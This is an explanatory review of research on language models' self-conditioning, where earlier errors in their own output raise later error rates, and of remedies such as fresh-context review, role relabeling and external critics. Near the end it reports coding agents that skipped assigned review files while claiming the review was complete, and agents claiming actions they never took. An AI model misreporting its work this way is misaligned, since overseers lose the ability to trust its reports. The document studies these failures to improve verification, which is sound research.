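# Fresh contexts, external critics and source relabeling as remedies for language models' self-conditioning

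## What self-conditioning is and how it was measured

A chat assistant built on a large language model reads the whole conversation each time it answers, including its own earlier answers, and tends to continue the patterns in them. If the earlier answers contain mistakes, later ones are likely to contain more. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call this self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The term can cover any pattern that a model picks up from its own earlier output, but errors are the easiest to count.

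To remedy self-conditioning, people who build on language models have tried checking the work in a new session, moving the earlier text elsewhere in the conversation, hiding who wrote it, discarding the history, and having a different model do the checking. Whether any of these should work depends on how a model comes to read its own words.

### Context, role labels and memory notes

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes how likely each possible next token is given all the text so far, called the context, then picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. In an ordinary chat, the model keeps no record between turns other than the context. When the user sends a third message, the software joins the earlier messages, the earlier replies and the new message into one long text, which becomes the context for the next reply.

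The software also puts a role label before each stretch of text to show its source: system (the operator's standing instructions), user, tool (the output of a search or a program) or model. To get a reply, it adds a model label and lets the model continue from there. This procedure doesn't check that the model wrote the text under its label. Anyone who controls the raw input can therefore put text there, as most experiments on self-conditioning do.

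Changing a single word in a model's own turn can shift its next answer. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) asked 22 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) a yes/no question, such as whether chess is a sport. He wrote Yes or No into the model's turn himself, then asked a different question about chess. The Yes and No versions of the conversation differed by one token, and nothing in them asked the model to be consistent. The planted answer still changed the odds of the next one, sometimes toward the same answer and sometimes away from it. Erasing a single direction in the models' internal activity left at most 17% of the shift in any model. These were opinion-survey questions, so the shift was not an error in itself.

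A chatbot asked to fix a program sometimes proposes the same broken fix again and again, then solves the problem at once in a new session. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) open *Pigeonholing* with this case, then measure the effect by putting wrong answers into the context, either as the assistant's earlier reply or as the user's suggestion. Performance of strong models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding, and it fell further as the same mistake appeared more often.

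An agent is a model plus a harness, the term *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses for the software that builds the context, runs the tools the model calls and tracks the state of the task. A long run can leave hundreds of the model's own turns in the context. Many agents also save memory notes and read them in later sessions, which carries earlier output, including any mistakes, beyond the conversation that produced it. Some notes describe what the agent itself can do, what it did last week or what it prefers. There is often no answer key for checking such statements, so the measurements began with sums, which have known answers.

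The distinction between on-policy and off-policy text also matters in all the experiments. On-policy text is text that the model itself generated, while off-policy text is text that someone else wrote or an experimenter planted. Planting lets the experimenter control the number and position of errors, but a planted error may be one that the model would never have made, which can matter a good deal. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained models to spot and correct artificial errors in chains of reasoning, but the skill carried over poorly to the models' own errors. Even when a model caught its own mistake, it often repeated it. Nam and colleagues combined the two approaches in their mathematics and coding tests by sampling the model many times and planting its most common wrong answer.

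### What a constant error rate would do

Long tasks go wrong even without self-conditioning. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of all the others, and a single error ruins the task. Then the chance of getting through H steps is p multiplied by itself H times. Set that equal to a target success rate s, solve for H, and the result is the horizon formula that Sinha and colleagues use:

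H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, this gives −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps, so a model that is right 99% of the time per step has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. At p = 0.98, the horizon is about 34 steps. When accuracy is near perfect, H is roughly 0.693 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. Sinha and colleagues take their paper's title from the optimistic conclusion that accuracy gains that look tiny on a short test can make much longer tasks possible.

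The formula assumes that p is constant. If errors make further errors more likely, p falls as the run goes on, and accuracy on the first few steps poorly predicts accuracy on the rest. The chance of an error-free run is then the product of the separate success probabilities for each step. For example, if the error rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step, the chance of an error-free run drops below one half at step 29, compared with step 69 at a constant 1%.

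Recovery counteracts this, because an agent that notices its error can still finish. Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated or failed. A clean run becomes contaminated with probability 3% per step, and a contaminated run fails permanently with probability 5% per step. With no recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, about 60% survive. The probabilities are invented, but the example shows why a remedy that only sometimes restores a clean state could still be useful.

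The usual benchmark curves cannot show whether an agent's error rate rises during a task. They plot the agent's success against task length, measured by the time a human needs. The philosopher Toby Ord read such a curve in 2025 as a sign of a constant error rate, and in 2026 as a sign of a falling one. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the same curve can come from tasks whose error rate falls, tasks whose error rate rises, or a mix of easy and hard tasks that each have a constant rate. Measuring how the error rate changes within a task requires scoring each step, and preferably intervening during the task.

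### The planted-history experiment

Sinha and colleagues wanted a task so simple that neither knowledge nor planning could be the obstacle. Their prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with an integer between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user gives one or more words, and the model must look up their values, add them to a running total that starts at zero, and reply with only the total. In one example with two words per turn, the user first gives "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), so the correct reply is 57. The user then gives "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), which bring the total to −39.

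In the first experiment, models from two families, Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma3 (4 to 27 billion), did the task with one word per turn and answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. The models stayed near perfect over long stretches when they had to do only lookup or only addition, but their accuracy slipped when they had to carry a total forward.

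Once a running total is wrong, every later total could be wrong too, so counting correct totals would show accuracy collapsing after the first error. Sinha and colleagues therefore score each update to the total. If the model's previous total was 60 when it should have been 57, and the next word is worth 10, then 70 counts as correct. They call this measure turn accuracy. Carrying an old error forward does not by itself lower turn accuracy, but it still fell over the course of the runs.

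The models may have done worse because their context was getting longer, which often hurts language models' performance whatever the context contains. They may also have been reacting to their own mistakes. In an ordinary run, the length of the context and the number of errors in it increase together.

To separate the effect of length from the effect of errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what fraction of these were wrong, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100. When the error fraction is zero, the history contains 99 correct answers under the model's own role label. There are no errors to imitate, so any drop in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 100 must come from length. They then raised the error fraction while keeping the length the same, so any further drop must come from the errors.

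Both effects appeared. With an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose. This second drop is causal evidence for self-conditioning, since the experimenters set the error rate themselves. But the planted errors were off-policy, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model's own errors, which may follow some habit of that model, reduce later accuracy more or less than planted ones.

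### Larger models and thinking models

When the history contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 improved steadily with model size, and the very large models in the study (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect. But scale did not prevent self-conditioning, and even these models became less accurate as the planted error rate rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest this happens because models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and larger models are better at it. The same ability lets a model pick up a new task from a few worked examples in the prompt. A history full of wrong sums also acts as a set of worked examples, which makes another wrong sum the most likely continuation.

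Asking for visible step-by-step reasoning did not fix the problem. Testing this was difficult because the Gemma3 models soon stopped writing out their reasoning when the earlier turns contained none, even when explicitly told to reason. This is itself an example of a model continuing the pattern of its own turns. The experimenters had to generate flawed reasoning with a program and insert it into the earlier turns along with the answers. Accuracy still fell as the error rate in those turns rose.

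Results differed for thinking models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (rewarding good results) to write out long reasoning before each answer. With thinking enabled, the Qwen3 models held their accuracy at turn 100 no matter how many of the earlier answers were wrong, even if all were. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have made the models more inclined to get the task right and less inclined to continue the text. Or the cause may be that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model thinks about each turn more or less afresh.

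These explanations imply different remedies, either changing the model's training or changing what it reads. The experiment does not settle which explanation is right, though a few observations favour the second. The reasoning did not refer to the earlier answers, which the model can do without because the user's turns still contain every word it needs. Models without thinking also did better when the experimenters removed most of the history, whereas a prompt to re-check the total at every turn gave mixed results.

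Thinking does not always solve the problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models hard problems together with one or two wrong draft solutions, and told them to verify each draft before solving the problem anew. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B scored 55.6% with no draft, 30.6% with one and 20.6% with two. GPT-5's score on the same set fell only slightly, from 88.8% with no draft to 88.1% with one and 86.3% with two. Across 11 models and eight tasks, the typical loss was 10 to 20%, and losses remained substantial on most tasks even when the models were told in the prompt that the draft was wrong.

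The two setups differ in ways that may explain the conflict. Cheng and colleagues' drafts are whole solutions, with an argument that can draw a reader in, while a running total is a single number. The drafts also came from a pool of strong open models and were placed in the prompt rather than in the model's own turns, so this is not self-conditioning in the strict sense. But it does show that a thinking model can follow wrong text when there is more in it to follow.

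### Failed agent runs

Adding up dictionary entries differs greatly from an agent's work, so Sinha and colleagues also looked for similar behavior in a public collection of failed agent runs, in which other researchers had annotated what went wrong. They estimate that roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants), 48% on ALFWorld (a household simulation in text) and 33% on WebShop (a simulated online store) resemble self-conditioning.

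These figures are rough. Sinha and colleagues read the annotations by hand and looked for failures attributed to the agent repeating its earlier mistakes. They counted categories such as an illogical plan that followed from earlier errors, or a misjudgement of progress based on the agent's own previous output. Nobody altered a history to see whether the run would have gone better, and an agent that repeats itself because the task is too hard would look much the same as one misled by its own history. The percentages are also shares of failed runs, so they do not show how common the problem is across all agent work. Sinha and colleagues also warn that judging which steps are correct in such tasks is subjective.

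*The Cost of Failure* (2026) later provided better evidence for one of the three benchmarks, ALFWorld. Its matched interventions show that keeping failures in the context lowers success by more than the extra length alone would. In ordinary runs of Qwen3-8B, the agent succeeded 40.1% of the time when the paper's error measure was zero and 6.7% of the time when it was 0.4 or higher. This gap is partly due to harder tasks producing more errors, so the causal claim depends on the interventions. A failed action in ALFWorld also leaves both the agent's command and the environment's error message in the context, and only the command is the model's own output.

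### A wrong value that nobody corrects

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) examined a simpler kind of damage. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, kept a ledger for 400 steps. At each step it received a record and wrote one line, which began with a count of the records so far. The model's own answers went back into its history, right or wrong, so the text was on-policy. The model never got the count wrong in 20 runs, or 8,000 steps.

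At about step 100, Serval then replaced the count in the model's latest line with the true value plus ten and let the run continue. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false value and never returned to the true one. In a second set of runs, he also placed a short reminder of the correct count before every later message, and all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps.

Serval measured how a single old error persists, which the running-sum experiment leaves out by design. Suppose the true count is 101 and the history shows 111. If the model next writes 112, the count is wrong but the update is correct, so turn accuracy would register no error. Sinha and colleagues instead measured how old errors lead to new ones. An agent can have either problem, and a remedy for one may not help with the other. Serval also notes that the task told the model to carry the previous value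 forward, so copying the false count in a sense followed the instructions.

Two further results are relevant to remedies that add text. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant material before each message, the previously flawless count failed in every run. Lists of codes that the model had already seen had the same effect, although they were meant to help with another part of the task. In a later 200-step test with the irrelevant block in place, the count failed in 15 of 20 runs. It failed in none when an exact reminder preceded each message, and in 19 when neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder.

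A single reminder, given after the first error, was much less reliable. Of 15 runs that received one, five never recovered, and four recovered but then made errors again. The experimenter knew the correct count and supplied it, whereas a deployed agent would need a trustworthy source for it. These results come from one small model and a count that goes up by one, and Serval warns against extending them to harder arithmetic.

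### Three things a remedy can remove

When a model rereads its own mistake, three things are present together: the wrong text, a sign that the model wrote it, and the weights (the learned numbers that define the model), which are the same for writing and checking. The sign may be the role label or a stated author, meaning a sentence in the prompt that names the writer.

The most direct approach is to remove the wrong text. A fresh context does this for checking by giving a new session the item to be judged without the conversation that produced it. A context reset removes most of the history and continues the task from a short starting text. The flawless histories of Sinha and colleagues show the possible gain, because they remove the errors and keep everything else. But someone has to know which text is wrong or accept losing correct text with it. If the mistake is in the item to be judged,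 it remains in the new session.

Role relabeling keeps the text the same but presents it as someone else's, such as the user's. Changing or removing a statement in the prompt about who wrote the text does something similar. Relabeling should help if models are less critical of text because it is marked as their own, but much less if wrong text misleads them whoever wrote it. The planted histories cannot be used to distinguish these possibilities, since every planted error appeared under the model's own label. However, the drafts in *Contextual Drag* did harm when placed in the prompt, and the wrong answers in *Pigeonholing* also did harm when presented as the user's suggestions, so the label cannot explain all of the harm.

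Both of these changes leave the model's weights the same. If a model misreads a minus sign because of a quirk in its training, a new session of the same model may misread it again, even with no history in its context. Only an external critic, a different model that reviews the work, removes this source of error, and only to the extent that the two models' weaknesses differ. In practice, an external critic usually also works in a new session and reads the answer as somebody else's, so if it catches more errors than the original model did, any of the three changes could be the reason.

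## Checking the work in a fresh context

To have a model's work checked in a fresh context, the user, or a program acting for the user, pastes the finished result into a new session and asks for a review. This adds one step to the obvious method of asking in the same conversation. The user or program then takes the findings back to the original session, or to another new one, for correction.

Checking the work in a new session takes little compute because the model has far less to read. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) estimates that a typical working conversation has more than 50,000 tokens, while the result and the review request together have about 5,000.

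### Re-checking in the same session

Sinha and colleagues tried same-session checking on their running-total task. They prompted the model at every turn to re-validate the total it had last reported, recompute the whole sum if necessary, and only then add the new word's value.

The Gemma3 models, which wrote out their reasoning, became more accurate in the early turns. But the checks made every reply longer, so the models ran out of context window (the maximum length of text a model can read) much sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply than it had without the checks. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved. They went over the sums at length in their reasoning and sometimes made new arithmetic errors. The checks also had little to fix, since these models had not shown self-conditioning on this task.

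Much of the drawback of recomputing the sum every turn comes from the extra additions. With one word per turn, a model that adds each new value to the old total performs 100 additions in 100 turns. If it recomputes the whole sum every turn, it performs 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 additions, and it can get any of them wrong.

### Errors that a model recognises when asked separately

A language model can catch an error in a new session that it missed in the old one. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes/no questions about whether a number is prime, whether some US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, or whether a series of flights connects two cities. These questions were hard to answer without intermediate working, but both models nearly always began with yes or no and justified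 the answer afterwards. Asked whether 10,733 is prime, GPT-4 answered no and explained that it equals 3 × 3,577, which is actually 10,731. When asked in a new session whether 10,733 is divisible by 3, GPT-4 correctly answered no.

ChatGPT answered 39.9% of the original questions correctly, and GPT-4 answered 16.6% correctly. Yet in new sessions ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. In the original replies, the models committed to an answer in the first word and then produced falsehoods that fit it. Zhang, Press and colleagues call this hallucination snowballing, and it is self-conditioning within a single reply. Telling the models to think step by step made them much more accurate, but about 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors contained a snowballed claim.

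These recognition rates probably overstate how well a fresh session would catch errors when reviewing a whole document. The researchers, or ChatGPT on their behalf, had already found the doubtful claim and turned it into a short question, whereas a reviewer with a whole document has to find the claim first. The rates also cover only false claims. Every number in the prime test was prime, so a model that answered no to every question about divisibility would have scored 100%.

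A new session can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) separates questions that a model gets wrong only under a snowballing prompt from those it gets wrong with or without one. A fresh context can be expected to help only with the first kind. Snowballing persists in larger models. In *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), a claim without factual support was 1.28 times as likely to follow another unsupported claim as to follow a supported one at the small end of the model range tested, and 2.85 times as likely at the large end. Part of this effect is due to hard topics, on which many claims are unsupported. Looking only at answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims partly controls for topic, and the ratio still rose from 1.08 to 1.71.

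*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a method based on the same idea. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check its facts, answers them, and revises the draft. For example, if a draft list of politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton, the model writes the question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", answers Chicago, and leaves her out of the final list.

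Dhuliawala and colleagues compared several ways of answering the check questions. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers in one go with the draft in view. In the two-step version, the model answers the questions in a second prompt that leaves out the draft. In the factored version, the model answers each question in its own prompt, so it sees neither the draft nor its other answers. The researchers separated the prompts because models that can see a false statement in their draft tend to repeat it.

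They ran the method on the open model Llama 65B and measured precision, the share of listed names that were correct. On 56 questions such as "who are some politicians born in Boston", precision was 17% without any check, 29% with the joint version, 36% with two steps and 32% with the factored version. On 55 harder list questions, the figures were 12%, 15%, 21% and 22%, in the same order. In both sets, checking helped even with the draft in view, and hiding the draft helped further. On a third set of 418 factual questions, the joint and factored versions both raised precision from 40% to 50%. Hiding the draft did not raise it further, but helped the model find a few more of the correct answers.

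Factored checking reduced the number of correct names as well as false ones. On the first set of questions, the average answer contained 0.59 correct names and 2.95 false ones without a check, compared with 0.38 and 0.79 after factored checking. This is a drop of about 36% in correct names and 73% in false ones.

Chain-of-Verification goes further than an ordinary review in a new session because the new context contains a question instead of the claim, so the model has no wrong statement to agree with. The method works best for facts that a short question can test, but the answers still come from the model's memory. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without outside data the method may confirm wrong answers, especially in specialised fields such as engineering.

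### Cross-Context Review and its correction

Song tested the plain procedure, in which the reviewer gets the whole result and has to find the errors unaided. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 items in Korean: ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. The five errors planted in each item, 150 in all, were a wrong fact, an internal contradiction, something that would not work in its intended setting, something readers would misunderstand, and an important omission. For instance, a function that counted business days treated Saturday as a working day.

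The same model then reviewed each item three times under each of four conditions, for 360 reviews in total. In the fresh session, it saw only the item and a request to check for the five types of error. In the second condition, it reviewed the item once in the session that had produced it. In the third, it reviewed the item twice in that session and could see its first review during the second. In the fourth, it reviewed the item in a new session that also included the original request for it.

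Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines two measures. Precision P is here the share of the reviewer's findings that match a planted error, and recall R is the share of planted errors that the reviewer found. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A reviewer who reports four problems, two of which are among the five planted errors, has a precision of 50%, a recall of 40% and an F1 of 44%. Listing every conceivable complaint would raise recall but greatly lower precision, and F1 is low when either is low. Song computed F1 for each item and averaged the results, so the last column below can't be calculated exactly from the other two.

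| Review condition | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, item only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Same session, one review | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Fresh session, item and original request | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

All four scores are low. On average, the fresh reviewer found 1.4 of the five planted errors in each item and reported 3.1 problems that matched none of them. A few of those problems may have been real errors that nobody had planted, which the scoring would count as false alarms.

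In the paper's first version, Song reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives and that the ranking was the same in every run. Song found that neither claim held up while reusing the data for later work. The statistical tests had covered only the first run, in which the fresh session scored 37.2% and the single same-session review 25.7%. In the second run, the same-session review scored higher, 28.6% to 25.0%. In the third, the fresh session that also had the original request scored highest.

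Song excluded the third run of the single same-session review. In that run, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, and Song could not confirm that they were unedited output from the model. With the remaining runs averaged, the fresh session clearly beat only the second review in the same session (p = 0.004). Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two conditions were equally good. Against a single same-session review, p was 0.26, and against the fresh session with the request it was 0.057. If Song had kept the excluded run, both would have been 0.043, below the customary threshold of 0.05.

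The study supports getting a second review in a new session, because repeating the review in the old session produced about as many findings but fewer correct ones. It does not show that a new session is better than asking once in the original conversation.

A difference in language complicates even the clear result. The model wrote its same-session reviews in Korean, the language of the conversation, and its fresh-session reviews in English. The model may review better in English, but the scoring program matched findings to Korean descriptions partly by keyword, which would lower the English reviews' scores. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) also points out that the comparison with the single review changes both the history and whether the reviewer can see the request.

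### How models rate their own code

Song planted the errors, so the model was not reviewing mistakes it had made itself. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, show that this difference can matter a great deal. They had models write patches for real software issues from SWE-bench (a collection of bug reports and feature requests with tests for checking solutions). The models then rated how likely each patch was to be correct, and the tests showed which patches were correct.

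A model rated its patches in three settings. In the new-context setting, the patch appeared in the user's turn as a proposed solution to the issue. In the previous-turn setting, the same patch appeared in the model's own turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn setting, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply.

Khullar and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in the new context, 0.92 when the patch was in its previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn.

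The AUROC fell because the model raised its ratings mostly for failing patches, which are the ones the check most needs to catch. Ratings for working patches rose little, so the gap between the two groups narrowed. Adding a point to every rating would have kept the patches in the same order and left the AUROC unchanged.

The effect was much weaker when another model had written the text. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, AUROC was 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn settings. Across the ten models in the study, ratings were inflated mainly when a model rated its own patches. A developer who tests a checker on other people's code could therefore find that it works in either setting, then deploy it to check its own code in the same context, where it works least well.

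This may also help explain why Song found so little difference between a fresh session and a single same-session review. The errors in Song's items were added to the finished text, so they may have been less typical of what the model writes when the task is to write something correct. Song also asked for a list of errors, whereas Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating.

Longer reasoning did not remove the bias. In a test with a related measure, Claude Sonnet 4 rated the security risk of patches with known vulnerabilities, and a larger budget for hidden reasoning had no consistent effect. In some cases the bias weakened as the reasoning got longer. Khullar and colleagues suggest this happens because the whole exchange then looks less like the model's own earlier output.

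They used the same kind of risk rating to compare the effects of stated authorship and position in the conversation. They put the patch in the user's turn of a new context and either told the model that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or said nothing about the author. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale across these three conditions. Perceived risk fell far more when the model rated a patch it had actually generated earlier in the conversation.

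The new context seems to have improved the ratings by moving the patch from the model's turn to the user's turn. The previous-turn setting contained only the patch and a request to rate it, so there was no long working history to discard. The experiment therefore shows that a model checks its own patch better when the patch is presented as a user's submission. It doesn't show how much a fresh context would add by also dropping many turns of history, because Khullar and colleagues did not study long agent runs.

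### What tools and a narrower task add

A general request for review leaves the model to decide what to examine, so a second fresh reviewer with a different focus may find errors that the first missed. Song had Claude sessions review a draft of the paper itself. One new session found 15 errors, mostly in the numbers, logic and structure. Another, which concentrated on the references, then found wrong or invented author names in seven of the 15 references, which the earlier reviewer had missed. The case has no control condition, but the errors occurred naturally and were not planted for a test.

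*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured what tools and narrower tasks add when the same model does the work and checks it. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 each made ten attempts at each task from five benchmarks of office work, such as financial reports and spreadsheets. A checker then chose the best attempt without access to the correct answer. The full system splits the checking between separate contexts. One goes to the source files or redoes the calculation to settle points on which the attempts disagree. Another looks for evidence against the points on which all ten agree. A third, which has the records of both but not their conversations, chooses the attempt and can correct the result. The checkers also have a library of written instructions on common faults, such as a growth rate that covers the wrong years.

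| Who chooses among the ten attempts | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No one (average attempt) | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| The model, by reading them | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| The model, with source files and tools | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choice only | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, choice and correction | 53.4 | 56.1 |

Reading the attempts in a new context barely raised the average score across the five benchmarks. Access to the files and tools added one or two points, and the division of labour together with the instructions added about two more. A method that compared attempts criterion by criterion without access to the files did about as well as the checker with tools, so the smaller gain doesn't require tools. Corrections based on the evidence then brought the total gain to more than six points.

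Separating the contexts helped only modestly. When the researchers merged the two investigations into one context, the average score fell by 0.8 points with either model. Without the library of instructions, it fell by more than two points. These results show that a new session does little to make up for not knowing what to check or lacking the means to check it. The researchers never had the session that did the work also do the checking, so the study can't show how much a fresh context helps in itself.

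The study also found that errors can survive when a model starts afresh several times. On one benchmark, the researchers examined 917 cases in which all ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 agreed, and the shared answer was wrong in 34% of them. The attempts were separate runs, so they could not have copied the error from each other. When all the attempts agreed, VeriHarness's choice scored only 0.6 points above the average attempt, compared with 6.1 points when they disagreed. In about 70% of the unanimous errors that the checker let through, it had tested a correct intermediate result, but the mistake was in a later step.

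Tools also help within the same session. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that work by typing commands into a computer. For each run, they found when the agent first had a complete solution, recreated that state on a clean machine and ran the official grader on it. They could then compare the agent's own check with the grader's result.

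The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases, usually by running something. When a check reported an error, there was one 92.7% of the time. But the checks caught only 61.4% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only 49.4% of the errors they caught. When a check found no error, the solution was correct just 51.5% of the time.

That last figure depends on how many of the first complete solutions were correct. Out of every 100, about 32 were correct, and roughly 29 of these passed the agent's check. About 26 of the 68 wrong ones also passed. A pass therefore raised the chance that a solution was correct from about a third to a little over a half, which is useful but a weak reason to stop. If the agent wrote more correct solutions, a pass on the same check would be more convincing, because there would be fewer wrong solutions to pass.

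Average accuracy still rose as the agent checked and repaired its work in the original session, from 31.9% at the first complete solution to 57.3% at the end of the run. A compiler's error message is new evidence from outside the model, and it gives the model something definite to fix. Luo and colleagues did not try a fresh checker, so it is unclear whether the agent missed errors because of its history or because it chose its tests poorly.

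### What a fresh checker lacks

A reviewer who sees only the result may be unable to tell whether it is what the user asked for. A report can be accurate and consistent but omit a table the user requested, and nothing in the report will show that the table is missing. The VeriHarness checkers receive the full task description and compare the attempts with it, partly to catch requirements that all ten attempts missed. When Khullar and colleagues had raters judge a patch in a new context, the raters also saw the issue that the patch was supposed to fix.

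Song's results come closest to measuring this loss, and they are hard to interpret. The fresh reviewer that saw only the item found 13% of the errors that concerned the intended setting, while the single same-session review found 18%, as one would expect if the conversation contained useful requirements. But the fresh reviewer that also saw the original request found only 9%, and its overall F1 was lower than that of the reviewer without the request. Song suspects that any material from the production stage can anchor the reviewer's judgement. Song did not test the differences by error type for significance, and the difference in overall F1 narrowly missed the threshold, so these results are weak grounds for withholding the requirements. The checkers in VeriHarness and in Khullar and colleagues' experiment did well when they could see the task.

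A fresh checker may also need to know how an agent reached its result. An agent can claim to have sent an email it never sent, or produce the right file after deleting something it should have kept. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), several automatic checkers judged agent runs with planted faults and clean versions of the same runs. Checkers did worse if they could not read the trace, which is the record of the agent's actions. Giving them the trace narrowed the gap but added substantial cost.

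Reading the trace was not enough to catch one group of faults, in which the agent's claims did not match the final state of the system. Two checkers that had the trace flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones, while a checker that compared the recorded actions with the final state caught most of the faults and raised few false alarms. Giving the checker a trace also brings back much of what the fresh context was meant to leave out, including the agent's own account of what it did.

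A model in a new session can still skip part of a review or fail to disclose the gap, so it also helps to confirm that the review took place. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents either claimed that the review was complete or did not mention the gap. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting what a check covered and where, separately from how confident the checker is. VeriHarness keeps such a record by linking each claim it examines to the test it ran and the evidence it found.

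## Moving the text to another role in the conversation

Relabeling a model's earlier words as the user's is easy because the rest of the conversation can stay in place. Khullar and colleagues' coding experiment gives some reason to expect it to work, because models rated their own patches more accurately when the patches appeared in the user's turn. But a remedy for self-conditioning should also lead the model to correct its mistakes, not just rate its text more accurately.

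### The same error in the user's turn and the model's

Self-Correction Bench, a set of test problems released in 2025 and since revised, measures how often models make that correction. Each problem contains a planted error, which appears either in the user's turn, where the model replies to it (the external condition), or in the model's own turn, where the model continues from it (the internal condition). The rest of the context is identical. If a model corrects the error in the user's turn but not in its own, lack of knowledge can't explain the failure.

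The easiest part of the benchmark contains 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as that 1 + 1 is 3 or that the letter after A is C. Another 1,313 items are school math problems in which a language model altered one step of the solution and carried the mistake through to a wrong final answer. The remaining 448 are harder math problems with more realistic errors.

Write E for the share of errors that a model corrects when they are external, and I for the share it corrects when they are internal. Then

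blind spot = (E − I) / E

Claude Sonnet 4, for example, corrected 97.4% of the errors in the school problems when they were in the user's turn and 65.5% when they were in its own. Dividing the difference of 31.9 points by 97.4 gives a blind spot of 32.8%. This means the model failed to correct about a third of the errors it could correct for a user when they appeared to be its own.

Across 14 open-weight models that answered without a thinking mode, the average blind spot was 64.5%. Closed models had blind spots too. Claude 3.5 Haiku's was 15.7% on the trivial questions, 62.9% on the school problems and 78.9% on the harder ones. Claude Sonnet 4 had its largest blind spot, 57.2%, on the trivial questions. It corrected 99.7% of those errors when they appeared in the user's turn but only 42.7% when they appeared in its own, so the difficulty of the problem does not explain the gap.

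The blind spot is a ratio, so two models with similar blind spots can gain very different amounts from relabeling. On the harder problems, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B both had a blind spot of about 89%. Moving the error to the user's turn raised Qwen3-32B's correction rate from 8.3% to 75.4%, but raised Llama's only from 2.0% to 18.1%, since Llama could not correct most of these errors under either label.

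The gap also appears outside mathematics. In a test that requires tracking objects as people swap them, Qwen3-14B corrected 99.6% of external errors but 9.6% of internal ones.

### Errors that models had made themselves

All these figures come from planted errors. When the experiment used errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, presenting them as the user's led to a correction in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases.

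The models in this test were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and the errors came from existing collections of model answers. After relabeling, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 9.9% of 274 of its own errors from a collection of mathematical solutions, and 10.8% of 130 factual errors and 4.3% of 138 mathematical ones from another collection. The same model corrected 65.2% of the planted errors in the school problems when they were external. It may have the knowledge to catch more of its own errors than these low rates show, but relabeling still left about nine in ten of them uncorrected.

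The difference is roughly what one would expect, because an experimenter can plant errors on steps that the model nearly always gets right, where it would rarely make its own. If a model knows how to do 95 of the 100 steps in a set of problems, errors planted at random will land on a step it understands 95% of the time, while its own errors will cluster in the other five. Relabeling can help the model correct a slip on a step it understands, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. Consistent with this, excluding olympiad-level problems raised the correction rates on the mathematical collection to between 10.5% and 12.5%.

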